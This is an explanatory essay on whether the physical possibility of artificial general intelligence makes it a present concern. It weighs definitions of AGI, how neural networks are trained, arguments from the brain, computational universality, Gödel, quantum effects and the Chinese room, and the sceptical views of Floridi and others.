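# Does the physical possibility of artificial general intelligence make it a present concern, and what is known about its design?

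## The question and its terms

In a long dispute about artificial intelligence, one side argues that a machine as intelligent as a person is physically possible and could do great harm, so people should take it seriously now. The other side replies that possibility alone is not enough reason for concern, and that nobody can usefully prepare for a machine whose design is unknown.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do a single job, such as playing chess. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Sceptics include the philosopher Luciano Floridi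 and Yann LeCun, a founder of modern neural-network research. Floridi objects to treating a bare possibility as a forecast, and told Public Seminar that the "singularity", a supposed runaway growth of machine intelligence, is akin to astrology. LeCun asks to see a design first. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use words differently, beginning with "possible".

### Four grades of possibility

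A person who calls AGI possible may be making any of four claims. The weakest is that AGI is logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. A stronger one is that it is physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature do not forbid it. A still stronger one is that it is feasible, meaning that people could build it with knowledge and resources they have or can foresee. The strongest states how likely AGI is to exist by a given year, for instance that it will more likely than not exist by 2040.

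An event can be logically possible but physically impossible. An example is a lorry crossing a road bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland, roughly 3,000 kilometres, in a thousandth of a second. The description contains no contradiction, but the lorry would have to travel at about ten times the speed of light.

Now suppose the lorry drives at an ordinary speed across the North Atlantic on a floating bridge moored to the seabed. No law of nature rules this out, since hollow steel floats and floating bridges already carry traffic over lakes and fjords. But the moorings would have to reach down several kilometres and the deck would have to survive North Atlantic winters, and nobody has a method or a budget for either. The bridge is therefore physically possible but not currently feasible. If engineers solved these problems and worked out a price, it would become feasible, but it would still be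 unlikely to be built by 2040, because ships and aircraft already make the crossing and no government would have much reason to pay for it.

Showing that physics permits a technology does not show when it will arrive, although showing that it is likely by 2040 also establishes the weaker claims, including that it is physically possible. People skip the steps between possibility and likelihood often enough that *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists forecasting "could" instead of "will" among the fourteen mistakes that Ord, a philosopher, sees in thinking about AGI's arrival.

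Participants in the dispute make claims of different grades. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI*, an essay from about eighteen months into the chatbot boom, grants that AGI does not appear to violate any law of physics, but says that nobody knows how to create it or what it is, "except as a concept". He suspends judgement on the rest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes a claim of the strongest grade. He now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, having said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years off. Evidence that AGI is physically possible does not settle whether his forecast is right.

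The comparison with the bridge is misleading in one respect, because engineers can say what makes the bridge infeasible and could estimate how far present methods fall short. For AGI, the shortfall is unknown. Evans compares the situation to watching a rocket climb without knowing how far away the moon is. A critic can therefore justifiably say that nobody has shown AGI to be feasible, but would have to prove the further claim that it is infeasible.

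### What counts as AGI

Published definitions of AGI disagree about what to measure and what level of ability qualifies. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed expert definitions of human intelligence and drew one sentence from them: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Legg and Hutter then defined a score that adds up the reward an agent collects in every environment a computer could simulate, from a coin-guessing game upwards, with simpler environments given more weight.

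Under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this definition among the closest to a consensus. However, the definition does not set a score at which AGI begins. Nobody can compute the score exactly either, and Legg and Hutter admitted that they did not know how well a human would do.

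A group at Google DeepMind that includes Legg later proposed a scale for AGI. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", rates a system by how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" AGI equals or does slightly better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The scale counts the ability to learn new skills but not physical work.

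OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a high bar. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* points out that the other definitions it compares only require a machine to match people. Morris and colleagues place the charter's threshold at their "Exceptional" level, two levels above the "Competent" level that they think fits most older conceptions of AGI. Two forecasters who both expect "AGI by 2030" can therefore be predicting different machines. OpenAI's own wording also varies, and its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans".

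Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition chosen. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test.

Legg and Hutter's measure would give Astra a score but would not determine whether it is an AGI. The current test closest to their idea is probably ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. Either score would suggest far more generality than Deep Blue had, but ARC-AGI-3 samples only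 a small part of "all environments".

Astra is an AGI of some level on the DeepMind scale. Morris and colleagues rated the 2023 ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", and Astra can hardly rank lower. It is debatable whether Astra has reached "Competent", since they published no benchmark and declined to specify what share of tasks a system must pass.

By the charter's definition, the answer so far is no. The day after the launch, Bauschard (2026) concluded in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the public evidence did not show superiority at most economically valuable work. Figures given by the Chinese commentator 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* support the same conclusion. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office processes, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks. These percentages do not compare Astra with human workers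 on the same jobs, so they neither prove nor refute that it meets the charter's condition.

Morris and colleagues reserve the term "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms every human being across a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not qualify because they rate it as superhuman at only that one task. They expect most of the extreme risks to appear at the "Exceptional" and superintelligent levels, and think that below "Expert" the harm will come mostly from what people do with the machines. They also separate capability from autonomy. The owners of a very capable system may use it as a tool, with a person controlling each step, or let it act on its own as an agent, and the two uses carry different risks. An argument that AGI is possible therefore does not show that a dangerous AGI is possible unless it also addresses the system's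 level of capability and how it is used.

### Specification and recipe

None of these definitions mentions a mechanism. Morris and colleagues made this a principle, arguing that a definition should cover what a system can do, not how it does it. A person can therefore know fairly well what would count as AGI without having any idea how to build one.

"Nobody knows the design" is also ambiguous, because "design" could mean a design specification or a training recipe. A design specification is a description complete enough that engineers could build the system from it and say why it works. Evans gives the example of the Saturn rocket that carried astronauts to the moon, and says Isaac Newton could in principle have worked out from its weight, thrust and fuel whether it would get there. Today's leading AI systems come from training recipes, which list an architecture, data, an objective and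 an amount of computing power. Together these produce a system whose inner workings nobody wrote.

The recipe produces a neural network, a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The network takes in numbers that stand for the words of a text or the dots of a picture. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. In a common arrangement, the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Many units side by side make a layer, each layer feeds the next, and the last layer produces the answer. Engineers choose the number of layers and the connections between them, which make up the architecture. They start the weights as random numbers, so the first answers are nonsense.

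Training changes a network's weights to improve its answers. The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and its answer is *w* times the input. Suppose the data contain the input 2 with the correct answer 6, and *w* starts at 1. The network answers 2, which misses by 4. The engineer has chosen a measure of error in advance, say the square of the miss, so the error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error, the rate at which it changes as *w* changes. The slope here is −16, so a slightly larger *w* would reduce the error. The training program multiplies the slope by a small number, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from *w*, which raises *w* to 1.8 and the answer to 3.6. Another step raises *w* to 2.28 and the answer to 4.56. After enough steps, *w* settles at 3, a value found through training rather than entered by the engineer.

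Developers train a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, by the same procedure, but with billions of weights. Its data are text, and its task is to guess the next word or piece of a word. The network assigns a probability to every candidate, and the error is large when it gave a low probability to the word that came next. A method called backpropagation finds the slope for all the weights in one sweep, and the program adjusts each weight slightly. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Usually they add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This second stage does much to turn a predictor of text into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out a long job.

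People write the training program, and another company with the same recipe could produce a similar system, but neither company could go through the billions of weights and say what each is for. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), expects the behaviours that emerge from the technology to become "increasingly difficult to predict". So it may be true both that nobody holds a design specification for AGI, as the sceptic says, and that somebody holds, or will soon hold, a recipe that produces it. Whether such a recipe exists is a question about evidence, and the lack of a specification does not answer it.

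### Three senses of "present concern"

A present concern, in the broadest sense, is a danger that justifies some work now, whenever it may arrive. People who call AGI a present concern may mean that it warrants research, regulation or alarm, and these claims need different amounts of support.

Research is the least demanding response to a possible danger. A few hundred people can study the danger without imposing anything on anyone else, and a non-negligible chance of a problem that may take a long time to solve is enough to justify paying them. In its charter, OpenAI called the timeline to AGI uncertain while committing itself to the research needed to make AGI safe.

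Regulation puts duties on other people, so a legislator has to specify which systems a rule covers. The disagreement over definitions then becomes a practical problem, because a law about "AGI" in the charter's sense might leave out Astra, while one based on the DeepMind ladder might include the ChatGPT of 2023. Evans separately objects that the technology is public, that the chips will spread, and that "you can't ban mathematics". This is an argument against prohibition, but it has much less force against a duty to test a system or report an accident, and none against research.

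Alarm means treating the danger as an emergency and immediately giving up other valuable things to avert it. "Possibility is cheap" is a good reply to alarm that rests on possibility alone, because calling something an emergency requires a probability and a date. OpenAI's charter included a clause that roughly met this requirement. OpenAI would stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared its values and care for safety and came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger was to be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Evans prefers to expect one more wave of automation, with its pains and scandals, after which life goes on. Ord's list of mistakes, however, includes treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

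## Whether a general intelligence is physically possible

Two arguments support the claim that the laws of nature permit AGI. The first is that the human brain is a working example of general intelligence. In the second, the physicist and quantum computing pioneer David Deutsch argues from the theory of computation that a general-purpose computer with the right program would be enough for AGI. Deutsch's conclusion is stronger and also easier to dispute.

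### The brain as an existence proof

An existence proof shows that a thing is possible by pointing to an instance of it. For general intelligence, the argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a physical object, and everything it does follows from the laws of nature.
2. The human brain is generally intelligent.
3. No law of nature reserves general intelligence for objects that grew or evolved.

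If all three are true, the laws of nature permit a generally intelligent machine.

In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a May 2014 newspaper article, Hawking and his co-authors, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote that no physical law prevents particles from forming arrangements that "perform even more advanced computations than the arrangements of particles in human brains". Tegmark stated the underlying assumption in a Guardian interview excerpted by MIT News, saying that "intelligence is simply a kind of information processing formed by elementary particles moving around".

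The second premise is true by definition, since AGI means a machine with roughly the human range of abilities. Anyone who thinks the mind is partly non-physical can doubt the first premise. The logician Kurt Gödel, for example, thought that the brain must be "a computing machine connected with a spirit" (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018, *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*). Neuroscience has so far found nothing that requires a spirit to explain it, but the existence proof won't persuade a reader who believes in one.

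The third premise rests on the fact that nobody has found a physical law that limits intelligence to living tissue. It is hard to see what such a law would look like, because the known laws govern particles and fields and make no exception for manufactured objects. If engineers could assemble an atom-by-atom copy of a brain, it should behave as the original does, so on this reading the conclusion is almost trivial.

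Whether a material other than brain tissue could support general intelligence is a harder question. Birds showed that an object heavier than air can fly, and aircraft now fly without feathers or flapping. But a wax copy of a magnet does not attract iron, however exact its shape. The existence of human intelligence does not settle whether intelligence is more like flight or magnetism in this respect.

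Hawking's sentence also goes further than the three premises, because the human brain is evidence only that human-level intelligence is possible. The claim about "even more advanced computations" needs a further premise, that the brain is not already at a physical limit. The brain is far from the limit on speed, at least. A nerve impulse travels at up to about 100 metres a second, and a fast neuron fires a little over a thousand times a second, whereas signals in a wire travel at a large fraction of the speed of light and transistors switch billions of times a second. A machine that thought exactly as a person does, but did a week's thinking in an hour, would outdo the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the brain's existence in more ambitious arguments, based on emulation and evolution, but these bear on when AGI might arrive.

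### Deutsch's universality argument

In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch writes that AGI "must be possible" because of "the universality of computation". He sets a high bar, since he counts a program as an AGI only if it has every cognitive ability characteristic of people, above all the ability to create new explanations. His argument has two premises:

1. Given enough time and memory, a program on a general-purpose computer can emulate, in as much detail as one likes, anything that the laws of physics make physical objects do.
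2. The brain is a physical object.

It follows that some program would make a computer do whatever the brain does, including whatever makes people intelligent. If that is right, intelligence, unlike magnetism, does not depend on a particular material, and a silicon computer could be intelligent.

A universal computer can read a program and then behave like whichever machine the program describes, whereas a pocket calculator can only do arithmetic. In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal computer as an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. Adding hardware to a universal computer makes it faster or gives it more memory, but does not enable it to compute any new functions.

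People easily confuse Deutsch's premise with the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the common formulation, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. An effective computation is roughly one that a clerk could do with pencil and paper by following rules, without insight. The thesis could be true even if storms, stars or brains did things that no clerk could calculate, so it does not show that a computer can reproduce a brain.

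Turing's claim was about what a human clerk could calculate. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, extended it to nature, proposing that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. "Finite means" requires, among other things, that only a finite part of the machine moves at each step and that its rule can be written down in full. "Perfectly simulate" means that no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system it simulates. Turing's machine cannot do this for classical physics, where quantities vary continuously and a system has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which he argued satisfies the principle. On whole numbers it computes exactly the functions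 that Turing's machine computes, although it does some tasks faster.

Accounts differ on how firmly Deutsch established the principle. Deutsch (2018) says that he proved Turing's conjecture from quantum theory in 1985. The 1985 paper makes the weaker claim that the principle is consistent with what physicists know of the interactions in nature, and gives it the same standing as the conservation of energy, an empirical principle that new physics could overturn. Quanta Magazine (2015) describes a relaxed version, in which a quantum computer simulates systems efficiently and to any desired approximation. It adds that nobody has deduced even this version from the laws of physics, partly because nobody knows how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. It is unclear, for example, whether a computer could simulate the evaporation of a black hole.

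Copeland and colleagues, philosophers who study computation, are more sceptical still. They call the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system the "bold" thesis, and regard it as an open empirical hypothesis with no evidence against it so far. One possible counterexample they give is a pair of computers near a huge rotating black hole. General relativity appears to allow one computer to run forever while only an hour passes for the other. The pair could then determine whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do for every program. Physicists dispute whether anyone could build such a pair.

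This uncertainty has limited effect on the case for AGI because Deutsch's argument requires only that brains be computable. Its conclusion could still be true even if some other physical systems, such as rotating black holes, are not.

Universality holds only "given enough time and memory", however, and simulating a brain exactly would take more memory than any ordinary computer could have. Quantum particles can be entangled, so describing each one separately does not describe the whole system. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, points out that the number of parameters needed to describe them together grows exponentially with the number of particles. For 300 particles with two states each, it is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A brain contains something like 10²⁶ atoms. A simulation that tracks neurons and ignores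 most of the quantum detail might be manageable, but whether it would preserve intelligence depends on how brains work and does not follow from universality.

Deutsch's premise also leaves open how long the emulation would take. A program that took a million years to emulate one second of thought would satisfy the premise but would be too slow to do a person's job. Nor does universality help anyone find the program. Deutsch thinks that a theory of how people create explanations must come first, and he writes that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. This is consistent with his claim that artificial general intelligence "must be possible".

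### Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to show that computers cannot match the mind starts from a theorem Gödel proved in 1931. He showed that if a set of axioms and rules is consistent, is rich enough for arithmetic, and has proofs that a machine can check, then some true statement about numbers cannot be proved in it. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that minds therefore surpass machines, and the mathematician Roger Penrose has defended the idea since the late 1980s.

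Penrose applies it to claims that a certain computation never stops. A program that searches for a whole number that is not the sum of four squares is an example. Lagrange proved that every whole number is such a sum, so the search never ends. Penrose's argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an algorithm A captures every method by which mathematicians can establish claims of this kind.
2. Suppose also that they know A and trust it never to approve a false claim.
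3. Gödel's method then yields a particular claim G, of the same kind, that A cannot establish but that is true if A is trustworthy.
4. Anyone who trusts A therefore has good reason to accept G, and so can establish something that A cannot.
5. This contradicts the first supposition, so no algorithm that mathematicians could know and trust captures their understanding.

The second supposition is the weak point. People might run on an algorithm that they cannot identify or cannot verify, in which case nobody could construct its G. Penrose calls this objection much more relevant than two others he considers, that mathematicians make mistakes and that the algorithm might be enormously complicated, and he adds that Gödel himself had this reservation. Penrose answers that natural selection could hardly have given our ancestors such a sophisticated mathematical algorithm, since it would not have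 helped them survive. But he also holds that evolution favoured conscious understanding because it was generally useful, and that mathematical ability came with it. A defender of computation can likewise argue that evolution favoured a general-purpose learning algorithm, and that mathematical ability came with that.

Copeland and colleagues raise a different objection, that the argument proves too much. Turing imagined "oracle machines", computers with an added component that answers some question no ordinary computer can answer, such as whether a given program stops. Penrose's reasoning applies to them too. If mathematicians use and trust a method that an oracle machine could carry out, there is a new G that the method cannot establish. The same holds for a stronger oracle, and so on without end. So if the argument refutes the idea that the mind is a computer, it also refutes the idea that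 the mind is any more powerful device that anyone can specify. Lucas accepted the conclusion that science can never fully explain the mind. Penrose wants a physical account of the mind, but he admits that it is hard to imagine how a physical theory could include an ability beyond that of all such devices.

The argument has even less force against AGI as most people define it. Turing observed that the Gödel limit applies to a machine from which "one is not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result". Human mathematicians publish mistakes and correct them, and a machine that did the same would be no worse than they are. Penrose also holds that brains obey the same physical laws as everything else, so even if his argument is correct, the brain is still an existence proof for general intelligence. The argument would rule out conventional computers, but not a machine that used the same physics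 as the brain.

### Quantum effects in the brain

Penrose needs a physical process that no computer can simulate. The known laws of physics appear to be computable, so he looks for it in undiscovered ones. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states, but an observer who measures it finds only one. Penrose thinks that gravity makes large superpositions collapse into a single state, and that an unknown, non-computable law determines which one. He and Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, and influences how neurons signal.

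The new law can act only if a superposition lasts long enough. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, which physicists call decoherence, and the brain is warm, wet and crowded. In *Why the brain is probably not a quantum computer*, Tegmark (2000) calculated how long superpositions in the brain would last. When a neuron fires, roughly a million sodium ions pass through its membrane, which is about 10 nanometres thick. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have those million ions on both sides at once. One collision is enough to destroy the whole superposition if its outcome depends on where a single ion is.

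Tegmark estimated that ions in a neuron lose their superposition within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds through collisions with other ions or water molecules, and that superpositions in microtubules last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The relevant neural processes take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, so even the fastest of them takes about ten billion times longer than the microtubule superpositions last. These figures are rough, but Tegmark calculated that even a neuron so small that only one ion crossed its membrane would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

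Penrose replies that Tegmark's type of calculation uses simplified models of cells, and that evolution might have produced structures that protect quantum states. In 2012 he cited experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan that appeared to show quantum effects in microtubules at body temperature, though he called them preliminary. For Penrose to be right, such effects would also have to last, spread across large areas of the brain and follow a law that no computer can simulate. Copeland and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of "not a shred of empirical evidence" for a non-computable brain, although they would not rule it out.

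Ordinary quantum effects in the brain would not show that AGI is impossible. They might mean that simulating the brain on a conventional computer takes a great deal of computing power, but a quantum computer could do it. Only new, non-computable physics would invalidate Deutsch's argument. Penrose proposes that such physics exists where quantum theory meets gravity, an area that current physics does not fully explain, so universality alone cannot refute him. Tegmark's calculations are better evidence against him because they concern the brain itself.

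### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle offered a different objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the rules give and passes it back. The replies look like a native speaker's to the people outside, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer also only manipulates symbols by rule.

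Many philosophers answer that the person is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the possibility of AGI does not depend on who is right, because Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker. A machine that did the whole range of intellectual work without understanding any of it would count as an AGI under any published definition based only on performance, and it could do as much harm as one that understood. Searle also allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

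Searle also objected that the computer was the latest in a series of metaphors for the mind, after steam engines and then telegraph systems. In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch answers that universality follows from known physics and is not a metaphor. A telegraph network cannot emulate a steam engine, whereas a computer can emulate both. But this shows only that a computer could reproduce what a brain does, and Searle's question was whether doing so amounts to understanding.

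### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that a computer could produce generally intelligent behaviour. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form a computer could run. They say that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, that its behaviour depends on context without any clear limit, and that it does not settle into a stable pattern from which one could draw representative samples. They conclude that neither equations nor training data will capture it.

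Small errors in a weather forecast grow quickly, so nobody can say whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular afternoon three months from now. But a simulation can still produce realistic weather. Penrose, who argues against the computational view, also says that chaos is a serious problem for predicting the actual outcome but may not be one for producing a plausible outcome. An AGI has to say something as sensible as a person might, which does not require predicting what a particular person will say.

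Landgrebe and Smith could answer that even plausible behaviour is out of reach, because a mind meets situations unlike any in its past. But people face the same difficulty, and children learn to cope from a limited sample of a changing world. The argument also assumes that a machine must model the human nervous system to equal it, which is doubtful, since aircraft designers did not model birds. The book also argued that machines would not master human language, yet ChatGPT appeared within months of its publication, and nobody had modelled a speaker's brain to build it. This shows that a machine can reproduce much of what a complex system does without a mathematical model of that system, though it does not prove that the same route leads to AGI.

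### Possible, but out of reach

A critic can grant that physics permits AGI but deny that people could ever build it. Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) make the most rigorous version of this argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept as a working assumption that human thought is a kind of computation, then try to prove that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from data.

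They imagine an engineer with every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she has time for, each one a situation paired with a human response, and the data contain no errors. She has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that responds in a human-like way slightly more often than random choice would. If two in every hundred possible responses are human-like, random choice succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and her program need only do a little better. The proof has four steps:

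1. Suppose that she has a method that always does this in a reasonable time, meaning one that does not explode as situations get more complicated.
2. Consider a known puzzle. Somebody supplies a stream of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which.
3. Give this stream to the engineer's method as if it were human behaviour, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, a perfect short program exists. If it does not, none does.
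4. The method has now solved the puzzle quickly. But complexity theorists have shown that the puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would also yield fast solutions to a huge family of problems that most of them believe have none. So the engineer's method almost certainly does not exist.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data in its third step. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, not on arbitrary labels presented as human behaviour, and the hard cases of the puzzle may look nothing like what people do. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore show only that no fast method can learn every possible pattern of behaviour, which is a much weaker result.

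Guerzhoy doubts that a small repair would fix the proof. A repair would need to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. It would also have to account for the biases of particular learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others. His objection seems to me decisive against the theorem as a barrier to AGI, because the same reasoning, with the labels changed, would make it intractable to learn to recognise handwriting or predict the next word, and networks already do both far better than chance.

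Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for getting large models to run on modest hardware, makes a more practical case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He points out that computation happens in physical devices, and that a chip has to move data from memory to the place where it does arithmetic. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic much more efficient, but not data movement. He thinks that graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, stopped improving substantially in performance for their cost around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time improvements, such as storing numbers with fewer digits. Each further step in a model's ability also takes several times more resources than the last. Hardware could meet that need while it was improving exponentially, but Dettmers argues that it no longer can. In December 2025 he estimated that scaling had perhaps one or two years left.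 His definition of AGI also includes physical work, which many definitions leave out, and this makes his standard harder to meet.

Dan Fu, who also works on making models run efficiently, answered the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He accepts that chips have physical limits but denies that AI is close to them. Training runs often use well under half of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and the models on the market reflect the hardware of a year or two earlier, so the full effect of larger clusters and newer chips is not yet visible. He adds that AI is already useful for difficult work, including writing the low-level code it runs on.

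Much of this dispute concerns how quickly costs will rise, and the period that Dettmers allowed runs to the end of 2027. If he is right, the present combination of chips and training methods will become too expensive before it reaches AGI. That would be an important result about feasibility, but his title claims more. The human brain is generally intelligent, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so the physical limits on moving and processing information do not rule out general intelligence.

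### What survives

AGI, meaning a machine that can do what people can do, is physically possible unless the mind is partly non-physical or an unknown law ties intelligence to living tissue. There is no good evidence for either exception. The hypothesis that a digital computer would be enough is well supported, though the discovery of a non-computable process in the brain could overturn it. Machines well beyond human ability are probably possible too, because the brain is far from the physical limits on speed, but no existing example demonstrates this.

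These arguments do not settle whether building a general intelligence is feasible. The brain shows that some arrangement of matter can be intelligent using little energy, and universality implies that some program is intelligent, but neither shows how to find the arrangement or the program. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues does not show that training will fail to find such a program, and Dettmers's limits apply to particular machines at particular prices.

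## Why possibility does not give a date

Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who compared the singularity to astrology, accepts that a superintelligent machine could exist but denies that this is a reason to prepare for one. He made the case in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), returned to the subject in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), and gave his fullest version in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). The 2016 essay compares the future of AI to a dark room where a visitor can either panic about monsters or turn on the light, which for Floridi means attending to the problems that AI already causes.

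### A merely logical "could"

Floridi thinks that people who warn about superintelligence use "could" in a very weak sense, meaning only that something involves no contradiction. In that sense, a person could be a butterfly dreaming that it is human, or could have just inherited $10 million from an unknown relative, but nobody would act on either possibility. He puts "superintelligence could develop" in the same class. By contrast, somebody who already feels unwell can sensibly say "I could be sick tomorrow".

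Floridi's best-known comparison comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody can disprove that the teapot is there, but that is no reason to believe in it. Floridi calls belief in a coming superintelligence "teapotism". He is equally unimpressed by warnings about what would happen if a superintelligence appeared. He agrees that people would be in deep trouble, but adds that they would be in deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

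Floridi argues that AI's continued improvement does not show that it is on the way to general intelligence. He compares it to climbing a tree, which is not the first step towards the moon because the journey ends at the top of the tree. He credits this remark, from memory, to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards. Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as a step towards a goal without showing that the path leads there. The climber gets closer to the moon with every branch, so measuring the progress more carefully would not expose the error. Floridi's own example is a car that can park itself in a tight spot. He sees no route from that skill to a machine with a mind of its own.

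Floridi also thinks that extrapolating a trend does not help. Some people have used Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to date the arrival of superintelligence. Floridi replies with a joke from The Economist. The average turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, so at that rate turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. Growth that starts out exponential often follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. This is a good reason to distrust a date extrapolated from a trend, but it does not show that AI will fall short of human ability, because we cannot tell from the early part of an S-shaped curve how high it will go.

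A colleague once told Floridi that people should take the singularity seriously because flying, too, had once seemed impossible. Floridi objected that the same argument would work just as well for anything else, such as immortality. He is right, because sceptics being wrong about one thing is almost no evidence that they are wrong about another.

Floridi says he would change his mind if somebody showed that something in "our current and foreseeable understanding of computer science" makes superintelligence even remotely plausible. In 2015 he wrote that nobody knows how to begin engineering true AI, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. By 2022 he put the intelligence of all current and foreseeable machines at zero, and added that any number of zeros still sums to zero.

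Floridi's remark about zeros depends on what he means by intelligence. He believes machines can act successfully without being intelligent, and he expects them to outperform people at more and more tasks. Like Searle's Chinese room, a machine could perform well enough to count as an AGI while Floridi still rated its intelligence at zero.

### More than a teapot

The teapot comparison leaves out two facts about AGI. Human brains are an existing example of general intelligence, whereas nobody has ever seen a teapot in solar orbit. People are also trying to build AGI. Russell's teapot is absurd because nothing could have put it there. If several large companies were hiring rocket engineers and had announced plans to put a teapot into orbit between Earth and Mars, "There could be a teapot up there in ten years" would be an ordinary prediction, though it might be wrong.

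The roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain in this way in 1976. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes him as saying that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility" of heavier-than-air flight before people mastered it. His argument relies on an existing example, while that of Floridi's colleague relies on the past mistakes of sceptics. Nobody can make Moravec's argument for immortality, because there are no immortal people.

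The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that AGI is only logically possible, but it does not show when AGI will be built. Evidence that is the same in every year cannot favour one year over another. In Plato's time and in 1902, birds were equally good evidence that flight was possible, but the first aeroplane was more than two thousand years away in Plato's time and one year away in 1902.

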